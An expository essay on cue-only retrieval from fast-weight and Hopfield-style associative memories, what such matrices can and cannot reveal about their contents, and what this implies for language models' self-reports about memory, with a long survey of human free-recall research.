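# Cue-only retrieval from fast-weight memory and what it means for a model's self-reports

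## What it means for a memory to answer only when cued

An associative memory retrieves an item when given something linked to it, much as the first line of a song brings back the second. Ordinary computer memory instead retrieves whatever is stored at a location the program specifies. Engineers have built associative memories since the 1960s, and in recent years one kind has reappeared in language models, the programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. This memory is a grid of numbers that the network updates as it processes text. A suitable cue retrieves what was stored with it, but the grid holds no list of its contents. That makes it hard to know what such a model could truthfully tell a user who asks what it remembers.

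### Weights that change while the network reads

A neural network is a long calculation on vectors, which are lists of numbers. For example, (2,1) is a vector with two entries, but language models use vectors with hundreds or thousands. The network turns one vector into the next mostly by multiplying it by a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. The numbers in these matrices are the network's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little over a large body of examples. After training, they stay the same for every text, and they are called the slow weights.

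Some networks have a second set of weights, called fast weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes designs in which the slow weights compute a change to the fast-weight matrix at each step of the text, and the network applies that change at once. Because the fast weights depend on what the network has read so far, they can serve as its short-term memory. Their current values are the state, written S. In the simplest version, S starts as all zeros and stays the same size whether the network reads a sentence or a novel.

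The slow weights turn each incoming word into three vectors, which the network uses to write to this memory and read from it. The value is the content to keep. The key is the vector under which the network stores that content. The query is the vector that the network presents to the memory to retrieve content. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to the entries in a book's index, which only help a reader find a subject, and values to the text on the page, which explains it. In this comparison, a query is the term that the reader looks up.

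One more word is needed, because a query has to come from somewhere. The cue is whatever supplies it: a user's prompt, a fragment of a pattern, or the model's own previous output. (A person who types a question never touches the matrix. The slow weights compute a query from the person's words, and the matrix only ever meets that query.)

### Three ways to keep two items

Suppose a store has to hold two items, the value (2,1) under the key (1,0) and the value (0,3) under the key (0,1).

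A numbered list stores two items in positions 1 and 2. A program can retrieve both by reading the positions in order until the end, without knowing anything about the contents beforehand. Finding the item that belongs to a given key takes more work.

A key-value table keeps each pair in its own row. Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, call such a place a slot, meaning a set of storage elements reserved for one item. To read the table, a program compares the query with every key and returns either the value whose key fits best or a blend of all the values, weighted by fit. Fit is usually measured by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a growing table of this kind, called the key-value cache, for the text it has read.

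The matrix does away with rows for items. For each item the network multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key, which gives a small grid, and then it adds the grids together. The first item gives [[2,0],[1,0]], where each inner bracket is one row of the grid. The second gives [[0,0],[0,3]]. Their sum is

S = [[2,0],[1,3]].

Superposition means storing many items by adding them into the same entries. To read, the network multiplies S by the query, taking the dot product of each row with the query. For the query (1,0), the top row gives 2×1 + 0×0 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1, so the result is (2,1), which is exactly the first stored value.

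| Query | What S returns | What that is |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (2,1) | the first value |
| (0,1) | (0,3) | the second value |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.8, 1.2) | mostly the first value |
| (1,1) | (2,4) | both values added together |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | nothing |

The first two answers are exact because the two keys are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. In two dimensions, no third key can be at right angles to both. If the network also stores the value (1,0) under the key (1,1), the matrix becomes [[3,1],[1,3]], and the query (1,0) returns (3,1) instead of (2,1). Adding a third row to a table would not have changed the first two. The difference between (3,1) and (2,1) is crosstalk, the error that other items with similar keys add to a retrieved value.

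### What "cannot be listed" could mean

The claim that nobody can list the contents of such a matrix runs together at least three claims:

1. Without a query there is no output.
2. Nothing in the matrix marks where one item ends and another begins.
3. The network has no operation that goes through the keys one after another.

The memory gives no output without a query because any matrix times the zero vector is zero. This is a rather weak claim, because it covers only one way of reading the memory. An outside reader (an experimenter's tool that decodes the state directly) can print the entries 2, 0, 1 and 3 with no query. The rule also doesn't hold for every memory that works by queries. A transformer converts its fit scores into shares that add up to one. If the table above used that method with the same two items, a zero query would fit both keys equally, and each value would get a share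 of one half. The output would be the average of the two values, (1,2), rather than zero or a list of both.

The missing marks are a more serious problem because the four entries of S do not record that two items were stored. In the two-item example, the columns of the matrix are the two values only because the keys were convenient. After the third item is added, the columns are (3,1) and (1,3), neither of which was a stored value. Different sets of items can add up to the same matrix.

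A memory that adds its items together can still be able to list them, however. *Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables* (Goodrich and Mitzenmacher, 2011) describes a store made of sums that can do this. Each item goes into several cells, which a fixed scrambling rule picks from its key. Each cell keeps three running totals: the number of items in it, the sum of their keys and the sum of their values. Suppose key 5 with value 20 and key 8 with value 30 share a cell. The cell holds 2, 13, 50, and those numbers alone aren't enough to separate the pair. But if key 5 is also alone in another cell, that cell holds 1, 5, 20, and the count of 1 shows that the sums are a single item's key and value. The program records that item and subtracts it from the shared cell, which leaves 1, 8, 30, the second item. With high probability, this process yields the complete list as long as the number of items stays below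 a threshold that the designer picks in advance. Above the threshold listing fails, but it works again once enough items are deleted. A simple fast-weight matrix also stores sums, but it has no count and no separate sum of keys, so its contents can't be listed this way.

Whether the network has an operation that goes through the keys depends on its wiring. The table shows that this is a separate question from that of marks. A transformer keeps its rows separate, so an engineer could easily add a step that reads them in order, but the standard design has no such step and reaches the rows only through queries. A fast-weight network has no such step either, but when it is used as a language model, each word it writes becomes its next input, and the slow weights compute a new query from that input. If those queries happened to be (1,0) and then (0,1), the network would retrieve both values in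 turn without a list existing anywhere. Whether trained networks do anything like this has to be tested by experiment, which the wording "cannot be listed" tends to obscure.

### Self-reports, and three questions for a model

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) defines a self-report as a system's statement about its own internal states. For a model with a memory, that includes statements about what the memory holds. Perez and Long considered the self-reports of language models at the time spurious, partly because a model trained on human writing can produce the kind of sentence a human would write about themselves. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. The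 model's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Even an accurate self-report can be spurious. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer only because training taught it to.

A truthful report about memory requires a store from which the answer can be recovered, and how much the store must contain depends on the question. A user might ask "what goes with X?", "do you hold anything about X?" or "what do you hold?" Computer scientists have studied questions closely related to all three, for reasons unrelated to language models, and can say how much information a store needs to answer each.

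"What goes with X?" takes the least storage to answer, though the answer is a statement about X and hardly a self-report. In *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008) imagine a data structure that records whether each name in a fixed collection is a girl's or a boy's. It needs only slightly more than one bit per name because it doesn't keep the names themselves. For a string outside the collection it may return anything, so it may return "girl" for "teapot". Similarly, in the two-item version, the matrix S returns (2,4) for the key (1,1), although the network had stored nothing under that key.

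"Do you hold anything about X?" needs more, because now the output for teapots matters. One might hope to use the size of the returned vector as a familiarity signal, that is, a quantity that shows whether something is stored under a key without returning what it is. In the example this fails badly. The two stored keys return vectors of length 2.2 and 3. The key (1,1), shrunk to the same length as the other two to make the comparison fair, returns one of length 3.2, so the stranger looks the most familiar of the three. A small output is no better as evidence of absence, since the network may have stored a small value. (It is also an odd sort of check, in that the content has to come out before anyone can judge whether it was there. Gershman and colleagues point out that many standard models of memory share this trait.)

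A designer can plan for this problem by storing a short fingerprint of each key as its value, as Dietzfelbinger and Pagh do, and counting a key as present only if the lookup returns the right fingerprint. With a ten-bit fingerprint, a key that was never stored is accepted about one time in a thousand. Halving that error rate takes another bit per item, so a store of limited size can't eliminate these errors.

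Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derived the form those mistakes take. Their store gives each possible claim a score for how likely it is to be among the stored facts, which follow no pattern and are few among all the plausible claims. The least memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of non-facts, roughly the number of bits needed to distinguish the first set of scores from the second. If the score is a probability and the penalty is the usual logarithmic one, the best use of too little memory is to give all the facts the same high confidence, most non-facts zero, and a few non-facts exactly the confidence of a fact. Guo and Li are concerned with facts that training put into slow weights, and their theorem describes an ideal store in the limit of very sparse facts, but they found the same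 tendency in small transformers trained on random strings. The result means that a self-report such as "Yes, I hold something about X" can be wrong at full confidence even when the store is doing as well as its size allows.

Answering "What do you hold?" takes the most storage, because the user no longer supplies X and the keys themselves have to be recovered from the store. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) gives minimum sizes from which a comparison can be worked out. Suppose a store holds one bit about each of a thousand names, drawn from a billion possible strings. Returning the right bit for a given name takes about 1,000 bits. Telling whether a given string is one of the names, with one error in a hundred, takes about 6,600. Recording exactly which thousand names they are, along with their bits, takes about 22,400. These are minimums for collections without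 any pattern, and a real fast-weight matrix with many thousands of entries may well have room for its keys, so the figures rank the questions by the storage they need but don't prove that any particular network fails at the last one.

Asking about every X in turn is a good enough way to get a list when there are only four possible keys. But with a billion possible strings and one error in a hundred, the store would accept about ten million false names along with its thousand real ones. The Bloom filter, a classic and very compact store for membership, has this limitation. Goodrich and Mitzenmacher note that some users consider it an advantage, because someone who obtains the filter doesn't automatically get the list.

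Asking "what do you hold?" raises a further difficulty when the store is inside a language model. The question leaves out X, but the slow weights still compute queries from its words, as they would from any others, and the matrix returns whatever fits the wording. If the resulting query were (1,1), the two-item matrix would return (2,4), and a model that reported this as something it had stored would be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured a related effect in eight ordinary transformers, but they studied mood-like internal states rather than memories, so their result carries over only by analogy. They tracked four such states, including wellbeing and focus, with probes (simple formulas that read a state off the network's internal activity), and at each turn of a conversation they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9. Compared with an ordinary next message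 from the user, the rating question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and the model's rating followed the reading after the question much more closely than the one before it. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentioned no inner state, moved the reading just as far.

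## Matrix memories and the Hopfield network, 1969 to 1988

Matrix memories that store items by adding them together began as models of human memory. In the 1960s several researchers compared memory to a hologram, a photographic record in which every part of the plate carries information about the whole scene. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive. Their device was a grid of on-off switches. It stored a key-value pair by turning on every switch where an active line of the key crossed an active line of the value. In a later review of the group's work in Edinburgh between 1967 and 1972, Willshaw wrote that they had wanted memories that store information nonlocally, especially ones that nerve tissue could implement.

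Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced the switches with numbers. Each number grows by the product of the two signals that meet there, the same rule that produced the matrix S = [[2,0],[1,3]] from two items. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, proposed this rule for the connections between two groups of neurons. He chose it because, on average, it maximizes the wanted signal relative to the noise from other items. Gershman and colleagues list Kaoru Nakano (1972) among the inventors of the version in which each pattern serves as its own key.

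Kohonen showed in a simulation that items stored in such a matrix have no separate locations. He stored two patterns on a grid of 140 points, using 4,000 randomly wired memory elements instead of the 19,600 in a full matrix. Fragments of the patterns still brought back most of the rest. The missing elements left gaps in the recalled patterns but didn't delete either one.

### The wanted value plus crosstalk

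Write v⊗k for the grid that a value v and its key k add to the matrix. After n items the matrix is

S = v₁⊗k₁ + v₂⊗k₂ + … + vₙ⊗kₙ.

If the network presents a query q to a single grid v⊗k, the output is (k·q)v, the value multiplied by the dot product of key and query. S is a sum of grids, so its output is the sum of their outputs. Suppose the query is the stored key k₁ and this key has length 1. Then

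S k₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + … + (kₙ·k₁)vₙ.

Retrieval returns the wanted value in full, plus crosstalk from the other stored items. In the example, the keys (1,1) and (1,0) have a dot product of 1, so storing the third item added one copy of its value to the answer.

Crosstalk vanishes for every set of values only if all the keys are at right angles to each other. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d such keys. Random keys are nearly at right angles when d is large, since the dot product of two random keys of length 1 is typically about 1/√d. The errors from the other items partly cancel, and for values of similar size they add up to roughly √(n/d) times the size of the wanted value. With 10 items in 100 dimensions, the total error is about a third of the size of the wanted value.

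*Adaptive bidirectional associative memories* (Kosko, 1987) credits Kohonen with the best linear way to fill the matrix, which uses the pseudoinverse of the table of keys (a generalisation of dividing by a matrix). Recall is then perfect as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, whatever the angles between them. But the formula takes the whole table of keys as input, so anyone who applies it directly already has the list of keys.

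### One matrix, many lists

Even a matrix with no crosstalk at all does not determine which items went into it. Take two items with keys k₁ and k₂ at right angles, and make two new items out of them:

- the value (v₁+v₂)/√2 under the key (k₁+k₂)/√2
- the value (v₁−v₂)/√2 under the key (k₁−k₂)/√2

Multiplying out their grids and adding them gives

½(v₁⊗k₁ + v₁⊗k₂ + v₂⊗k₁ + v₂⊗k₂) + ½(v₁⊗k₁ − v₁⊗k₂ − v₂⊗k₁ + v₂⊗k₂) = v₁⊗k₁ + v₂⊗k₂.

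The mixed terms cancel, leaving the original matrix. In the example, the new items contribute [[1,1],[2,2]] and [[1,−1],[−1,1]], which sum to [[2,0],[1,3]]. The new keys are also at right angles, so the matrix returns the new values as perfectly as the old ones. Turning the keys and values by any other angle produces another list, so infinitely many lists give the same matrix.

Queries can't distinguish these lists, because both produce the same matrix S and therefore the same answer to any given query. S returns (2,4) for the query (1,1). That is a false memory if the network stored the original pair of items, and a correct one if it stored the new pair. A model with no record other than S can't determine which pair was stored.

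The matrix does not even determine how many items it stores, only the minimum, which for S is two. S could also hold three: the values (2,0) and (0,1), both under the key (1,0), and the value (0,3) under the key (0,1).

An outside reader can't identify the true list with the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits any matrix into pairs whose keys are at right angles to each other and whose values are too. Its result can look like the true list because it is unique, apart from signs, unless two pairs are equally strong. For the example, it produces a third list, shown here with rounded numbers.

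| List | One item (key → value) | Other item (key → value) |
|---|---|---|
| What the network stored | (1,0) → (2,1) | (0,1) → (0,3) |
| Sum and difference | (0.71, 0.71) → (1.41, 2.83) | (0.71, −0.71) → (1.41, −1.41) |
| Singular vectors | (0.47, 0.88) → (0.94, 3.12) | (0.88, −0.47) → (1.76, −0.53) |

The decomposition can recover the stored items only if their values, as well as their keys, are at right angles, and the values (2,1) and (0,3) are not.

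An outside reader with extra knowledge can sometimes recover the list. Suppose the reader has a dictionary, a fixed set of vectors from which all the keys come. If the dictionary contains only (1,0) and (0,1), the reader can recover the list by presenting each of them. If it also contains the two diagonal keys, the first two rows of the table both fit again, and the reader can choose between them only by knowing something about the values. For instance, if all values are whole numbers, the diagonal list is impossible.

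A dictionary of possible keys is much more useful to an outside reader when the matrix holds few items for its size. In a matrix with three columns, each key is a vector in three-dimensional space, and two stored keys span a plane. Every row of the matrix is a weighted sum of those keys, so the reader can work out the plane from the rows, provided that the two values don't lie along the same line. If the dictionary has a million keys, no three of them in one plane through the origin, then with exact arithmetic only the two stored keys lie in the plane worked out from the rows, and the reader can identify both. This fails in two dimensions because two keys span the whole space, so every key in the dictionary lies in it.

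The matrix alone provably doesn't contain the list of patterns stored in it, but the matrix and a dictionary together may well contain it. Even so, a dictionary doesn't add a step inside the network that would carry out the search.

### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, started from a weakness of the linear matrix. If a cue consists of 0.6 of one key and 0.4 of another, the matrix returns the same mix of their values, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield wanted a network that would settle on one of the two. In his design each pattern is its own key, so the cue is a fragment or a damaged copy of the pattern. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, which a good memory should complete from "& Wannier, (1941)".

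A pattern is a setting of N neurons, each on or off. Hopfield mostly wrote these states as 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic shorter. The network then works like this:

1. To store a pattern, it raises the connection between two neurons by 1 if they have the same state in the pattern and lowers it by 1 if they differ. This is Hebbian storage, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It produces the sum of grids from above with each pattern as both key and value, except that no neuron has a connection to itself.
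2. To recall a pattern, an experimenter sets the neurons to the cue.
3. A neuron, picked at random, multiplies the state of every other neuron by the connection to it and adds up the results. It switches to +1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if the sum is negative.
4. Other neurons do the same until none of them changes any more.

Suppose four neurons store the single pattern (1,1,−1,−1) and the cue is (1,1,−1,1), with the last entry wrong. The fourth neuron has connections of −1, −1 and +1 to the other three, so its inputs sum to −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. Because the sum is negative, the neuron switches to −1, which completes the pattern.

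Hopfield proved that this process must end. He defined an energy for the network, as physicists do for magnets. Each pair of neurons contributes the product of their connection and their two states, and the energy is minus the sum of these products. In the example, the cue has energy 0 and the stored pattern has energy −6. A neuron always takes the sign of its own sum, so a switch never raises the energy. Because the network has finitely many states, it must come to rest in a local minimum, a state where no single switch lowers the energy. The starting states that end in a given minimum form its basin of attraction.

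Hopfield ran simulations with 30 neurons and 5 random patterns. When he changed up to 5 entries of a stored pattern, the network returned to the nearest stored pattern more than 90 percent of the time. With 12 changed entries, it did so 20 percent of the time. In a network of 100 neurons, two stored patterns that differed in only 10 entries often merged into one minimum, so even a perfect list of minima would have included only one item for the two patterns.

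Crosstalk limits how many patterns a network can store. For 10 patterns in 100 neurons, Hopfield calculated that crosstalk would flip about 0.9 percent of the entries, which should leave about 40 percent of the patterns free of errors. In the simulation, 60 percent were. With 15 patterns, about half stayed nearly intact, while the others changed into very different states. Later theory for very large networks put the limit at about 0.14 patterns per neuron. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) compares this with a theoretical maximum of 2, so most of the shortfall comes from the Hebbian rule, not the size of the matrix. The limit is also considerably higher when few neurons are active in each pattern, as Fusi explains in *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021). Modern Hopfield networks, which are closely related to transformer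 attention, can store far more patterns.

If a Hopfield network receives many more patterns than its limit, it loses all of them, not only the newest, but some information about them survives. Hopfield put 500 patterns into 100 neurons, and although none was stable, he could usually tell a stored pattern from a new one because fewer neurons switched in the first moments when the network started from a stored pattern. Such a network could be used to tell fairly well whether X had been stored, even though it could not retrieve X.

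Some minima are not stored patterns. If a pattern is stable, so is its reversal, with every +1 and −1 swapped, because each connection depends only on whether two neurons agree. The pattern (1,1,−1,−1) and its reversal (−1,−1,1,1) produce the same matrix, so no one can tell from the network which of them was stored.

Other minima, called spurious states, are mixtures of stored patterns. *A relativistic extension of Hopfield neural networks via the mechanical analogy* (2018) gives a mixture of three patterns as the simplest case. Each neuron takes the state it has in at least two of the three. For random patterns, the mixture matches each of them in about three quarters of the neurons. All three therefore influence the network about equally, and each neuron keeps the state that most of them share, so the mixture is stable. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024)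 cites proofs that the number of spurious states grows exponentially with the number of stored patterns. According to the same paper, the network almost never recalls a stored pattern near the storage limit.

### Listing by random starts

A Hopfield network can produce its stored patterns without a cue for any of them. An experimenter sets the neurons at random, lets the network settle, records the state it reaches, and repeats. This doesn't work with a linear matrix, because a random query returns a random mixture of the stored values. The Hopfield network's neurons can only be on (+1) or off (−1), which rules out the sums and differences that made the linear list ambiguous. Half the sum of two different patterns, for example, has a zero wherever they disagree, and no neuron can take that value.

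How long this takes is a classic problem in probability. Suppose there are ten patterns, all with equal basins and no other minima. The first start always finds something new. Once the experimenter has seen nine patterns, only one start in ten finds the last. The average total is 10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/1, or about 29 starts. If each pattern also has a reversal with an equal basin, half the starts end in reversals, and seeing all ten originals takes about 59. (An experimenter who treats a pattern and its reversal as one entry is back to 29, but then doesn't know which version the network stored.)

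Hopfield ran this experiment in 1982 to learn where the network ends up, not to make a list. With 30 neurons and 5 patterns, there were ten intended minima, counting each pattern's reversal. About 85 percent of random starts ended in one of the ten, 10 percent in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5 percent very close to a stored pattern. The basins differed greatly in size, and the network reached some of the ten states up to 20 times as often as others. If each basin, from smallest to largest, were about 1.4 times the size of the one before it, it would take about 120 starts on average to see all ten states.

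An experimenter can list the network's contents, but the list will include spurious states that nobody stored, and the experimenter cannot be sure it is complete, since a pattern with a tiny basin may not have turned up yet. Energy helps to identify the spurious states, because they usually have higher energy than stored patterns when the network is well below its storage limit. Hopfield also tried to make the network run through its contents in order by adding connections from each pattern to the next, but he could get no sequence longer than four states.

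"Unlearning" uses the same random starts to clean up the matrix. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, worked with networks of 30 to 1,000 neurons and noted that patterns of the same size are not equally easy to recall. In unlearning, the network settles into a state from a random start and then applies the storage rule in reverse, which subtracts a little of that state from the matrix. No one has to identify the spurious states first. *A relativistic extension* explains that spurious states far outnumber the stored patterns, so random starts lead to them and repeated subtraction removes them.

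That explanation doesn't fit well with Hopfield's own figures, in which 85 percent of starts ended in a stored pattern or its reversal, though his network had only 30 neurons. States can be numerous and still have very small basins. Unlearning could help even in that network, because the patterns with the largest basins come up most often and are weakened the most, which would make the basins more equal.

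*Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories* reports that unlearning also substantially increases how much a network can store. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) describes a variant by Plakhov and Semenov which, at a suitable strength, turns the matrix into the one that the pseudoinverse gives, up to a scaling factor. That matrix makes recall perfect for patterns that aren't weighted sums of one another, and the network reaches it without being given the patterns again. The reversals remain, however, because subtracting a state and subtracting its reversal change the connections in exactly the same way.

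### Reading the matrix backwards

Kohonen's matrix works in one direction, from keys to values. Kosko pointed out in 1987, and in the better-known paper on bidirectional associative memory that followed in 1988, that the same numbers also work the other way. The transpose of a matrix, written Sᵀ, exchanges its rows and columns. Since S is a sum of grids v⊗k, its transpose is the sum of the grids k⊗v, in which the values have taken over the role of keys. Presenting a stored value v₁ gives

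Sᵀ v₁ = (v₁·v₁)k₁ + (v₂·v₁)k₂ + … + (vₙ·v₁)kₙ.

This is a multiple of the key that belongs to v₁, plus crosstalk that now depends on the angles between values instead of keys. In the example, backward retrieval is poor even though forward retrieval is perfect. Sᵀ is [[2,1],[0,3]], and multiplying it by the value (2,1) gives (5,3), which is mostly the correct key (1,0) but has a good deal of (0,1) mixed in.

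Kosko reduced such errors by using on-off neurons on both sides and sending the signal back and forth until it stopped changing. In one example he stored the key 101010 with the value 1100 and the key 111000 with the value 1010, converting each 0 to −1 for storage. The key 101010 then produces the sums 4, 2, −2, −4, and switching positive sums on and negative ones off gives 1100. Sending 1100 back through the transposed matrix gives 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, which becomes 101010 again. In a larger demonstration he stored three pairs of letters as images, with 248 points per pair. He flipped 99 of the points in one pair, and the network restored both letters perfectly.

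Without the thresholds, the memory is linear, and passing the signal repeatedly through S and back through Sᵀ loses even a cue that is a correct stored key. Starting from the key (1,0), the signal's direction moves steadily towards (0.47, 0.88), which is the singular vector with the larger singular value but not a key under which anything was stored.

Thresholds also have a drawback, because a stable answer is no evidence that anyone stored it. Kosko proved that the back-and-forth process settles for every matrix, even one filled with random numbers. Kosko (2021), in *Bidirectional Associative Memories*, compares this to knowing that an aeroplane will land at some airport without knowing which one. In the six-neuron example, the input 000110 is closer to the stored key 101010 than to 111000, but the network returns 0101, the reversal of the value stored with 111000. Such networks also have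 limited capacity. Kosko tried to store 16 pairs of four-entry patterns in one, and in extensive simulations it never held more than eight pairs.

Backward reading shows that a matrix which returns values for keys can also return keys for values. It needs a value as its cue, so it can't produce a list without one, and it can't resolve the ambiguity between lists because Sᵀ contains the same numbers as S. A network that only multiplies S by a query lacks the backward operation because its designers left it out, and adding it would take no extra storage.

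## How people list what they remember, 1966 to 2024

In a free recall task, people see or hear a list of words once and then name as many as they can, in any order, with no outside cue for any of them. With long lists, everyone leaves some words out. The missing words may be gone from memory, or they may still be stored, but with nothing to prompt their recall.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, found a way to tell these cases apart. High-school pupils in the Toronto area heard taped lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, and 929 of them handed in usable answers. The words were grouped by category, and the pupils heard each category's name before its words but did not have to remember the name. One list had cow and rat under "four-footed animals" and bomb and cannon under "weapons". Half the pupils then opened a booklet of blank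 numbered lines, and the other half opened one with the category names printed in it. Both halves had heard the same things until then, so any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

On the list with 48 words in 48 categories, pupils given blank lines recalled about 15.7 words and pupils given category names about 35.5. The names helped much less when the list was short and each category had several words. With 24 words in six categories, pupils recalled 13.4 words without the names and 15.1 with them. Pupils could have guessed some of the extra words from the category names, but Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing explained only about a tenth of even this small difference. When the pupils given blank lines took a second test with the category names, they recalled more words, although they had not heard the list again.

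Tulving and Pearlstone called a word available if memory still holds enough to reproduce it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. The pupils with blank lines had many words available that were not accessible. Which words are accessible also changes from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving tested people three times in a row on the same list, and only about half the words were recalled in all three tests.

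### Each word as the cue for the next

Even the pupils who were given blank lines listed more than a dozen words without a cue for any of them. A memory that retrieves items only from cues can do this if each retrieved item becomes the cue for the next.

Around 1980, Raaijmakers and Shiffrin turned this idea into a model called Search of Associative Memory, or SAM. In SAM, words become associated while a short-term buffer holds them together (Recanatesi, Katkov and colleagues, 2015, *Neural Network Model of Memory Retrieval*). These associations later guide a series of attempts in which the model samples a word with some probability and tries to retrieve it. The search ends after a set number of failures, even if much of the list is still unrecalled.

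SAM fits the results of recall experiments closely, but it has many adjustable parameters. Naim, Katkov and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall*, object that such models can only explain a result after the fact. Their own model, which Romani, Tsodyks and others had been developing since 2013, is a drastic simplification of SAM:

1. Each item is a small random set of neurons. The similarity of two items is the number of neurons they share.
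2. Recall starts from an item picked at random.
3. From there it jumps to the most similar item, leaving out the one it has just come from. (Without this exception it would soon bounce between two items, because if B is the closest item to A, then A is also the closest to B about half the time.)
4. Once it makes the same jump a second time, it is in a loop and will find nothing new.

Suppose a memory holds six words. Bread and lamp share 7 neurons, lamp and horse 9, horse and rain 6, rain and lamp 5, violin and key 8, key and bread 4, and every other pair fewer than 4. If recall starts from bread, it goes to lamp, horse and rain, then keeps repeating those three words and never reaches violin or key. If it starts from violin, it goes to key, bread, lamp, horse and rain, so it recalls all six words before entering the same loop.

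Written this way, the model looks up the current item's row in a table of similarities, and a memory with such a table already has a list of its items. But Recanatesi and colleagues showed that a network can jump between items without a table. They simulated a Hopfield-type network of 100,000 neurons that held 16 memories in a single matrix of connections, with each memory using about a tenth of the neurons. Inhibition of all the neurons rises and falls in cycles. While it is low, the network stays in one memory. As it rises, random noise can push the network into a state where only the neurons shared by two memories are active. These shared neurons serve as the cue from which the network can move on to the other memory. The order of recall depends heavily on the first item and on the noise. Memories with more neurons are easier to recall, so the ones the network misses are not a random sample.

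### The square-root law

The simple model predicts how many items a person should recall. The derivation resembles the birthday problem of how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. Suppose at first that A's similarity to B had nothing to do with B's similarity to A. With L items in memory, each jump would then be equally likely to land on any of the others. After k items, the chance of landing on one already recalled would be about k/L, and the first such repeat would close the loop. On average, this would happen after √(πL/2) items, or about 12.5 out of 100.

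Shared neurons make similarity mutual, and recall then gets further for two reasons:

- A jump back to any particular earlier item has a chance of only about 1/(2L) instead of 1/L. If the link between that item and the current one were the earlier item's strongest, recall would normally have followed it the first time. It didn't, so the link is probably not an especially strong one.
- A return closes the loop only two times in three. In the remaining third of cases recall runs backwards through items it has already visited and then branches off to new ones.

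Together these bring the chance of a loop down to 2/3 × 1/(2L) = 1/(3L) for each earlier item. Putting 3L in place of L in the first result gives the number of items recalled, R, from a memory that holds M items:

R = √(3πM/2) ≈ 2.17√M.

A person with 16 items in memory should therefore recall about 9 of them, one with 100 about 22, and one with 10,000 about 217. The formula has no adjustable parameters to fit to the data. It assumes a long list and very sparse patterns, and it fails for very short lists, predicting 4.3 items recalled out of four.

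Testing the law requires an estimate of M, the number of words a person still remembers, because people miss or forget some of the words they see. Naim and colleagues recruited 1,039 people online and showed them lists of 8 to 512 words at a rate of one word every 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each person recalled one list and took a recognition test on another of the same length, in which they saw a pair of words and picked the one that had been on the list. Someone who doesn't remember the word still guesses right half the time, so if a fraction c of the answers are right for a list of L words, M = L(2c − 1). For example, if three quarters of people choose correctly after a list of 64 words, they remember 32 on average and should recall about 12.

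When Naim and colleagues plotted recall against list length, people recalled more with slower presentation, but the results for both speeds were below the predicted curve. When they plotted recall against M instead, the results for both speeds fell on the curve. Results for lists of short sentences, such as "Italians eat pizza", were slightly below it.

The weak point is the recognition test, because people can sometimes recall words that they fail to recognise. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 word pairs until they had completed two perfect trials, then failed to recognise about 10 percent of the words. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (1978), 54 people failed to recognise 53.4 percent of the famous surnames that they later recalled with a cue. The smaller error would hardly matter here, because if people held 10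 percent more words than the test showed, the law would predict only about 5 percent more recalled. If they held twice as many, the prediction would rise by about 40 percent and no longer match the number recalled. Naim and colleagues reply that the results for the two presentation speeds would not have fallen on one curve if the estimate of M were meaningless. That is a good reason to think the test measures something, but the results could still fall on one curve if the test missed the same share of words at both speeds.

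### Latching

In another family of models, recall moves from one memory to the next because active units fatigue. Russo and Treves (2018), in *Cortical free association dynamics*, study a network whose units each represent a patch of cortex. A unit is either inactive or in one of several active states, and a memory is a pattern of these states across the network. Once the network has settled into a memory, the active units gradually fatigue (adaptation), and the memory becomes unstable. Units that have the same state in a second memory then act as a cue for it, and the network may jump to that memory. Russo and Treves call a series of these jumps latching. Depending on its settings, the network becomes inactive after one memory, makes a few jumps and stops, or keeps jumping indefinitely.

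Ryom, Boboeva and colleagues (2021), in *Latching dynamics as a basis for short-term recall*, compared latching with the simpler model. Their network held 200 memories, and they made some of these easier to reach, as if those had just appeared on a list. The network hardly ever entered a loop, because its jumps do not follow a fixed rule, so the loop cannot explain why recall stops. The researchers therefore had to choose a stopping point, and how recall grew with list length depended on that choice. Counting items until the network first revisited one gave growth slower than the square root of list length, and counting until it first repeated a jump gave faster growth. Waiting until an item had been repeated twice gave roughly the square root, but the researchers call that measure somewhat contrived.

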